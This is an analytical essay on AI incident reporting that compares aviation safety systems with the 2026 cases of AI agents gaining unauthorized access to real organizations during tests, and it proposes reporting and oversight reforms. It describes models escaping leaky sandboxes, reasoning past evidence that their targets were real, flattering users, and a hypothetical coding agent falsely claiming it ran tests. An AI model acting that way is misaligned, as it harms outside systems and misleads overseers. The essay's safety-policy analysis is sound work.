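Anthropic began searching its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's incident prompted the search. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and by July 24 had found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. On July 27 it notified the three organizations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it had used. It published its account on July 30.

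The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had detected anything. The incidents happened because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test machines connected to the internet, while the instructions told the models they had no connection.

These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a person who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic could search its transcripts in a day or two once it knew what to look for, but until then it had generally run automated checks on only a sample.

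Meta also said that its models had entered real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet in one of its tests. The dates suggest that disclosures encouraged further disclosures, though Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest case of one company's causing another's.

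Both developers took much longer to discover their incidents than to disclose them. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach nine days after it began and disclosed this one day later. Anthropic found its incidents about three months after the earliest one occurred and disclosed them six days later.

OpenAI published a long technical report on August 26, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. Anthropic described each incident and promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, but held back the others to protect the organizations involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the precautions the company now asks outside testers to take, such as checking before each test that the sandbox is sealed.

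That post also reports some near misses. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found various faults in its sandboxes that models had used without compromising any outside system. Other developers could learn from a description of those faults, but Anthropic mentioned them only briefly.

These are the companies' own accounts, and a company has reasons to play down its failures. In July Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct matches what their developers intend. By the end of August, it thought that its own incidents and the British one reflected both poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way around evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for revising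 its account, but the revision also shows that a first report is weak evidence.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted, it requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

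The definition is narrow and excludes most near misses. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The main near miss that counts is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

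The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did damage on that scale. OpenAI might have had to report it under the provision on deception, but it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only evaded its controls.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses similar definitions but gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

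The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Mostly excluded |
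| RAISE Act (from 2027) | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Mostly excluded |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No separate report, but a report on a serious incident should include related near misses |

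The European code fits the Hugging Face case better than the American laws do, because a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if no one is injured. It is less clear how the rules treat a research model that the company never meant to release, since the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market.

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference to either company. The reporting period starts when a developer knows that it has an incident, and OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly within a day of that point. A law requiring reports of near misses might have helped more, if it had made someone ask in late May or on June 27 whether the agents' behaviour was reportable.

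SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. The European code asks signatories not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns with the authorities, and EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

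Whistleblower laws protect employees who expose their employer's conduct, while ASRS mainly protects people who report their own mistakes. SB 53 would give little help to an engineer who reported leaving a sandbox connected to the internet, because the law doesn't stop a company from punishing the original error.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In 2018 he hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared record, as airlines and regulators do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concludes that this has not happened as he hoped, mainly because companies fear legal liability. A victim's lawyer could use a company's frank account of how its product hurt someone as evidence against it. This risk has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta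 and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could improve a company's products, but other companies would learn nothing from it. He thinks governments should start with security incidents, because they have decades of practice sharing information about software flaws and the politics are easier. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting. In McGregor's view, existing reporting duties in Europe and California cover only the most serious cases, and nobody has yet built the means to collect and analyse reports on a large scale.

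Other industries have faced the same conflict between learning from incidents and punishing them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail, medicines and pesticides. They compared the systems on seven features:

- the goal, which is either learning or accountability
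- who submits and who receives reports
- whether the events concern safety, rights or security
- how close to harm an event must come before it is reportable
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

They found that few systems are designed for both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices on the other features. A country that wants both may therefore need separate systems, like those NASA and the FAA run for aviation in the United States. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly about accountability, so they leave room for a second system designed for learning.

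Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because they see different things. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. The AI incidents of 2026 support this advice. The victim was the first to detect one breach, while others were discovered only through the developer's own records.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

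The most detailed plan for a learning system is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, wrote the draft with members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face. The alliance, a group of technology companies and other organizations, published the draft for comment on August 4, 2026. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of how an industry can learn from confidential reports.

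The draft invites AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers to take part. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the main terms. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- entered or exploited someone else's system without authorization
- breached confidential information
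- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission

They would also report certain near misses. According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and a mistaken belief that the target was simulated would not exempt an event from reporting. Anthropic's incidents would therefore have been reportable.

The draft sets out a timetable:

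1. The member tells affected organizations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers that their data may be exposed.
2. It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. It publishes a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent this.
4. It gives an update on its repairs within 90 days.

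Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its permissions and a record of its actions. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. It could also publish tests and detection rules that other organizations could use directly.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have easily met the four-day deadline, since both had told the public by then. The near-miss rule could have mattered more. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal server had counted as a near miss, a report would have been due by July 9, two days before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the report to help, SAFE would have had to read it and send a warning within those two days, and Hugging Face would have had to know how to respond to the warning. That is a lot to expect, but NASA screens reports within days and sends alerts about urgent hazards.

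SAFE still appears to be a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as the current request for comments. The alliance joined the Linux Foundation on September 14 (Linux Foundation, 2026), but no final version of SAFE seems to have followed.

The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from the alliance is a more serious problem. The alliance had more than 120 members in August, including Amazon, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founders, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined when the draft appeared. Incidents at those two companies inspired the reporting system, so without them it would miss much of what it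 was meant to collect.

### How SAFE compares with ASRS

SAFE borrows the aim of NASA's system but differs from it in most other respects.

| Feature | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | NASA, a public agency with no power over the people who report | An exchange with independent governance drawn from the AI industry and other groups, which governments could only observe |
| Who may report | Individuals, such as pilots, controllers and mechanics | Members, mostly organizations |
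| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes for members, but joining is voluntary |
| What it covers | Incidents and hazards, but not accidents or crimes | Unauthorized access, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes names, and a regulation stops the FAA from using reports in most enforcement cases | The first report is confidential, but no law stops a court or regulator from demanding it |
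| Immunity | The FAA waives penalties for certain inadvertent violations | None |
| Public lessons | A searchable database, a newsletter and alerts | Recommendations and security tools, where publication is appropriate |

The most important difference may be who reports. A first officer can report to NASA without asking the airline, but under SAFE, an engineer who noticed agents exchanging messages would normally depend on the employer to recognize this as an incident and report it. OpenAI's leaders did not recognize the significance of the message board until July, so they would not have reported it before then.

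Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE was modelled on ASRS. He compared the software surrounding an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. But ASRS collects people's own accounts, not recorder data. SAFE's records would be very good for showing what an agent did but less useful for explaining why the on-call staff let a test continue, which takes a candid account from someone who was there.

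### The missing intermediary

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported himself to NASA after another radio call blocked part of a controller's instruction, causing him to clip restricted airspace. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he argues that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works because the reports go to NASA, a public body that neither regulates pilots nor sells anything. He says the SAFE draft has no equivalent body and admits governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers".

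Accascina worries that the companies closest to the leading AI markets will decide what counts as an incident and what the public learns. He compares SAFE to the management of internet addresses, which the United States began handing to a private body in 1998. He says that arrangement took about twenty years to win international legitimacy. He wants bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that already monitors AI incidents, to help shape the incident categories from the start.

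He also proposes that, by default, reports stay confidential and the lessons from them become public. Any exception would be narrow and expire after a set time. The company concerned could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but could not decide alone whether to publish.

The drafters partly answer this by recommending that SAFE operate neutrally, so that no single vendor controls its findings, and treat open and proprietary systems alike. Accascina accepts that industry can build such a system faster than governments can, and he does not want governments to have a veto or see confidential reports.

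Even so, a developer has reason to hesitate. Many alliance members build or sell AI products, and the alliance exists partly to promote open models, which compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Airlines agreed to pool safety data with their competitors, but they had government partners from the beginning. A public agency without enforcement powers would probably more easily win the trust of both open-model developers and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

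### Whether companies deserve immunity

SAFE offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been little pushback and that companies wanted to share. The alliance is counting on cybersecurity firms' habit of exchanging information about attackers. Unlike most of those exchanges, a report to SAFE would describe harm done by the developer's own product.

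Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, thought that pilots use ASRS because it gives them limited immunity, and that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same after a summer of containment failures. He added that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's error on radar, whereas the public depends on AI companies to reveal theirs. "What can SAFE offer?" he asked. Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record, which does not yet exist.

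Flores is right that outsiders can see little, though he overstates the point. Hugging Face detected the agents on its own systems and went public before OpenAI did, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

His objection to immunity is strong if immunity means excusing a company from responsibility. Few people would object to letting a pilot off a fine for straying from an assigned altitude and harming nobody, but a developer whose model breaks into another business has harmed someone who may want compensation. Even the FAA's waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

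Lawmakers could offer a narrower protection that stops regulators and opposing lawyers from using the report itself but lets them prove the same facts from other evidence. William Reynard considered this kind of protection more important to ASRS than the waiver of penalties. It would also ease McGregor's concern about creating evidence for lawsuits. But the developer often holds all the other evidence too, so the law would have to make sure that victims could still obtain the original test records.

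### Reports from outside the companies

Users and independent researchers find many flaws that developers miss, but SAFE would do little for non-members. These users and researchers have trouble finding where to send a report. A flaw in one model often exists in others, so a conscientious researcher might need to tell a dozen organizations, each with its own form. That can take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Some people post the flaw on social media instead.

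Their system, FLARE-AI, lets anyone prepare one report for all of these recipients. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes three companies' chatbots reveal private information. The researcher answers a few questions that determine the type of report, then fills in six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the three developers, a government security agency and a public incident database, and produces a file that their computers can read. The researcher chooses where it should go. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, which may be illegal even to possess, the system does not accept the material and directs the person to the proper authorities.

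Zhu and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic and Google, after surveying twelve existing reporting systems. The systems differed widely in what they covered, what information they collected and whether they allowed anonymous reports. At that time, reporting a flaw to one developer did not alert the others, just as United's warning about the approach to Dulles did not reach TWA in 1974.

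FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 as a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For other organizations, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the researcher had to send to them. Its designers are working with developers and database operators to automate this step. Recipients could still ignore a report delivered automatically, as airports and manufacturers can ignore an alert from NASA.

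## Which aviation practices fit the work of AI developers

A report from an outside researcher or a rival company achieves little unless somebody at the company receiving it can act on it. Three aviation practices are meant to make such action more likely: crew resource management (CRM), company-level reporting backed by a safety management system (SMS), and independence for the people who approve a product. All three relied on conditions that only partly exist at frontier AI developers.

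### What aviation's own use of AI suggests

Will Hunt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early case for learning from aviation in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020). Hunt found little evidence that competition was pushing aviation companies to cut corners on AI. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), companies used AI to plan routes and predict maintenance needs but held back from letting it fly aircraft. They were open about their mistakes and discouraged one another from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew the claim.

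Hunt wanted governments to invest more in testing AI, and regulators to develop standards together and encourage companies to share information about failures. But the restraint Hunt found in aviation had causes that mostly don't apply to AI developers. Certifying a new aircraft system is slow and difficult, and a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, whereas a chatbot's users may never hear about harm it did to someone else. Competition still distorted safety decisions at Boeing, which kept pilots' training short to help sell the 737 MAX. Hunt's study therefore supports copying aviation's incentives at least as much as its practices.

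Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI researchers often wrongly assume the technology is too new for older safety ideas to apply. Disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had organizational causes, including rushed work and warnings that never influenced decisions, and technology companies have the same weaknesses. One of the four authors works at Google.

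### Who the crew is and who can call a halt

CRM began with cockpit crews of two or three people. They had written procedures and a captain with legal authority, and they could all die if the aircraft crashed. They could also rehearse emergencies in a simulator.

An AI developer's work is split among several groups rather than done by a single crew. During a training run, which can last for weeks or months, engineers take turns watching for faults. Other people choose the data and the reward signals (the scores that teach a model which answers to prefer), and others test early versions. The on-call engineer is the nearest equivalent of a pilot, because they may have to decide within minutes whether to stop the run. A release decision is slower and involves testers, security staff, product managers and an executive, who may never all meet and who each see part of the evidence.

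An AI company can usually postpone a release, or save a half-trained model and resume training later. The delay may cost a lot of money, but it rarely endangers anyone. A flight crew, by contrast, cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, so a first officer who objects still needs the captain to choose another course. Developers could therefore give junior staff more power than a first officer normally has, by letting them call a halt themselves.

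Few developers have made clear in public who can do so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. They often could not tell who made the final decision or who had a veto. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the top score of 50% for promises to stop development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its highest risk threshold, while xAI wrote only that it might temporarily shut a system down.

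Some of these plans have since changed. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models in some circumstances. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require a pause. Any company can do that, so an employee who wants a pause can find little to cite in the clarification.

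An engineer on a night shift also can't tell from a company's promise whether they may stop a test. OpenAI's on-call staff faced that question two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and advised that the test could continue.

Kroll and colleagues argue that a junior person's objection will stand only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Otherwise people have to argue about that trade-off each time, usually with a deadline approaching.

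Large technology companies already make such decisions in advance to keep their online services running. In site reliability engineering, a company sets an "error budget", the amount of failure it will tolerate. If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, the company holds back new features. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

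This is good evidence that software companies can bind themselves in advance, although they have their own reasons to keep this rule because customers notice when a service is down. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment may have to come from outside, such as from a regulator.

### A release review with one uneasy tester

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests looked good and trial users liked the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests tracked flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it four days later.

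OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the measurements looked good. But the testers' warning, like the flight engineer's remark that United 173 would run "low on fuel", was correct yet contained no figure and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, no proposed action.

An invented case shows how a graded challenge might help. A developer plans to release a new version of its coding agent on Thursday. The new version writes better code, and most trial users prefer it. On Tuesday a junior tester reads 200 records of its work and finds six in which the agent falsely told the user that it had tested the code. In 200 records from the current version, the tester finds one.

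This is weak evidence. If the two versions were equally prone to the fault, at least six of the seven cases would come from the new version by chance about one time in sixteen. But the agent will perform two million tasks a day, so a 3% rate would mean 60,000 false reports daily, compared with 10,000 at the current version's apparent rate.

| Step | What the tester could say to the product manager |
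|---|---|
| Probe | "Has anyone checked whether the agent runs the tests it reports?" |
| Alert | "In six of 200 records it hadn't run them. With the current version it was one." |
| Challenge | "I'm not comfortable with Thursday. I suggest we compare 5,000 tasks from each version with the computer logs, which will take a day. Do you agree?" |
| Emergency | "I'm holding the release until we have that result." |

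The last step works only if the company has already given the tester that power. It might let any reviewer impose one 24-hour hold per release. An executive outside the product team could lift the hold but would have to record the reason. If reviewers held ten of forty releases in a year and found no problems, those ten products or updates would each ship a day late.

The logs show 140 false reports in the new version's 5,000 tasks (2.8%) and 30 for the current version (0.6%). The product manager might still argue that the better code justifies the higher rate of false reports. If the company had set a limit of 1% before anyone saw the results, the tester would not have to persuade a manager who has a launch date to meet.

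Developers can also rehearse such reviews by giving a team the evidence from an old release and seeing whether anyone objects. Kroll and colleagues also recommend the premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. People can then voice doubts without seeming disloyal. Still, most of the evidence that CRM changes behaviour comes from small teams doing familiar work in one place, and it may not apply to a review that lasts for days and involves dozens of people.

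### What developers have published about internal reporting

Airlines' reporting programmes worked when staff trusted the promise of protection and someone was required to respond to their reports. The company, the regulator and usually a union agree on the terms of an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), while AI developers have mostly written the terms of their reporting programmes themselves.

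OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in 2024, lets employees take a concern to a manager, human resources or the legal department. Since April 2024 they have also been able to report anonymously through a telephone or online "Integrity Line". OpenAI prohibits retaliation and recognizes employees' right to go to government agencies. Its revised policy sets out separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns, which is useful because a worrying test result may not involve any wrongdoing.

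Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules, which it published in March 2026 after introducing the latest version internally in February. The policy bans retaliation and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This option could encourage people to speak up when they have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse a colleague.

Other companies have disclosed less. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but did not publish it, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. Four companies told the institute they protected people who reported concerns in good faith, even if the concerns proved mistaken (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). These are the companies' own answers, and a survey of policies can't show how managers treat people who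 report concerns.

AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, warns that an internal policy usually gives employees no rights they can enforce in court. It cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people may try their employer first, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. Boeing's employees had similar doubts about Speak Up.

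A ban on retaliation also covers less than an ASAP does. It protects an engineer who reports that a colleague left a test computer connected to the internet. If the engineer reports making that mistake, however, the company could still punish the mistake itself. Developers could fix this fairly easily, because many software engineers already write "blameless" reviews after a service fails. They would have to treat safety errors the same way and state the limits of that protection, including what counts as reckless.

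### Named officers and lists of risks

An SMS also needs an accountable executive. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers, and eight scored zero on whether they had an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored highest, at 75%, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but it was unclear whether this officer made decisions or only advised on them. Microsoft came closest to naming the people responsible for particular risks. Only G42, an Emirati company, had a full management committee for AI risk. Its members include the company's general counsel and head of technology risk.

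None of the twelve companies described a central team coordinating all of its AI risk management. The scores are based on what companies published, so some may do more. Even so, an employee who doesn't know who is responsible for a risk can't easily report it to the right person.

A risk register lists a company's hazards, who is responsible for each, and the progress of any controls. Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in 2026, are a partial public equivalent, since they are meant to quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and announced in April that it had met two of them. Outsiders can use such documents to check whether a company did what it planned.

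Outsiders can also see when a company changes its rules. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The original deadline may have been unworkable, but Anthropic could relax it without approval from anyone outside the company, whereas an airline that missed a legal deadline could not extend it itself.

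Measuring risk is harder. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. The invented airline with the unstable approaches could count its landings, and a developer can similarly count false reports or attempts to leave a sandbox. The developer's records may be more complete than a flight recorder's. But it has no comparable way to estimate the chance that a new model will help someone make a biological weapon. An SMS therefore suits the everyday faults of deployed models better than the disasters that most of these frameworks were written to prevent.

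### Evaluators who depend on the company

An AI developer's evaluators decide whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. The company pays and promotes them, and they may own shares in it. If an evaluator with $1 million in shares reports a result that delays a major release, and the share price falls by 2%, the evaluator loses $20,000 for doing the job properly, and their colleagues lose money too.

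Boeing's unit members faced similar pressure over pay and job security, but they worked on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so a manager who pressured them was interfering with a federal task. The FAA could also take the work back, as it did after the MAX crashes. The United States does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so an evaluator who objects has no comparable authority to back them.

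Few developers have built a substitute. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which staff from outside a project check whether it followed company rules. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that audits of how safely AI organizations operate are still uncommon, even though a company's response to a worrying result can matter as much as the result.

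AI developers have taken some steps toward outside review. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an outside review of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This is better than letting the managers who wrote a report choose who checks it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, as described in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A rival's staff have no reason to be lenient, though they may have an incentive to judge a model too harshly. Because the models were already public, the tests also came too late to stop their release.

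A developer could go further without waiting for a law. Someone outside the product teams could set evaluators' pay, and the board could check each year whether evaluators who delayed a release had received smaller raises than their colleagues. These measures would reduce a manager's power to punish an evaluator, but they would not address evaluators' shares in the company.

### Objections and replies

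In *Safety culture for AI is important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Manheim supports building a safety culture but doubts that AI developers can easily copy one. He says people in AI disagree about the risks, which mostly involve rare or future events and often fall on others. Developers also have few routines, such as checklists, for dealing with those risks, and secrecy and weak unions add to the difficulty. These objections apply very differently to the three practices.

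| Objection | CRM | Reporting and SMS | Independent approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards are unfamiliar | Minor, since a tester can voice a doubt without knowing its cause | Serious, since nobody can rate the risk reliably | Serious, since there is no agreed standard to apply |
| Few repeated operations | Moderate, since teams get little practice | Minor for deployed models, serious for training runs | Minor |
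| No settled procedures | Serious, since there is no plan from which to call out a departure | Moderate | Serious |
| Secrecy between rivals | Minor | Minor inside a company, serious for shared learning | Moderate, since outsiders need access |
| Weak unions | Minor | Serious | Serious |
| Harm falls on outsiders | Moderate | Moderate | Serious |

Unfamiliar hazards are the hardest problem. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their safety by learning from accidents. AI developers may not get that chance if the first disaster is irreversible, or if models become dangerous before anyone has built adequate safeguards. A model might also conceal its capabilities during a test. Aviation offers little help with that problem because aircraft don't behave differently when they are being tested.

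Kroll and colleagues would answer that organizations fail in familiar ways whatever they build. The incidents of July 2026 support both sides. Pilots face nothing like a model that reasons its way around evidence, but aviation's practices could have helped with the open internet connection and the warnings that staff did not link. Manheim suggests attacking a system to find its weaknesses, along with audits and other ways of looking for future risks. Teams could repeat these exercises often enough to make up for some of the missing routines.

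Confidential reporting can work even when the people reporting are not in danger themselves, which weakens the objection about outsiders. Air traffic controllers and mechanics use it, although unlike pilots they do not share the passengers' danger. Danish controllers reported far more once the law protected them, although their personal danger had not changed. Legal protection therefore seems able to partly make up for the absence of personal fear. It does less to restrain executives, who would gain from a profitable release while other people bore much of the risk.

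Manheim also contrasts AI companies with airlines, where everyone understands that work stops if there is a safety problem. This gives aviation too much credit, as the history of the 737 MAX shows.

Skilled AI researchers have a partial substitute for a union because other companies want to hire them. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading experts do change employers when they think theirs isn't serious about safety. The threat of leaving may make managers listen, but it helps contractors and junior testers much less, whereas an ASAP protects even a mechanic who has no other job offer. A researcher who leaves also takes away knowledge that the remaining staff need.

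Secrecy matters least for practices that a company can adopt alone, such as letting testers hold a release. A developer can learn from other companies' near misses only if those companies cooperate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists near misses among the things developers could share.

### When a copied practice becomes a symbol

Even a practice that suits AI developers can fail if they copy only its outward form. Research on "high-reliability organizations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, describes habits such as treating small irregularities as warnings. Kroll and colleagues caution that a company cannot install these habits like software. Documents and audits can become rituals that reassure people without reducing risk. Manheim similarly expects most safety measures to turn into box-ticking where people don't care about safety.

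A developer might assign someone to argue against every release, much as a flight crew has a monitoring pilot. But Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent wasn't sincere. Such a critic also needs access to the evidence, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The critic may see only the slides the product team chose, whereas a monitoring pilot has the same instruments as the captain.

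An outsider could look for occasions when a practice changed a decision. Suppose a developer gives its reviewers the right to hold a release, and after fifty releases nobody has used it. It is more likely that the reviewers didn't think they could safely use it than that nobody had a doubt, because even airline crews trained to speak up often stay silent.
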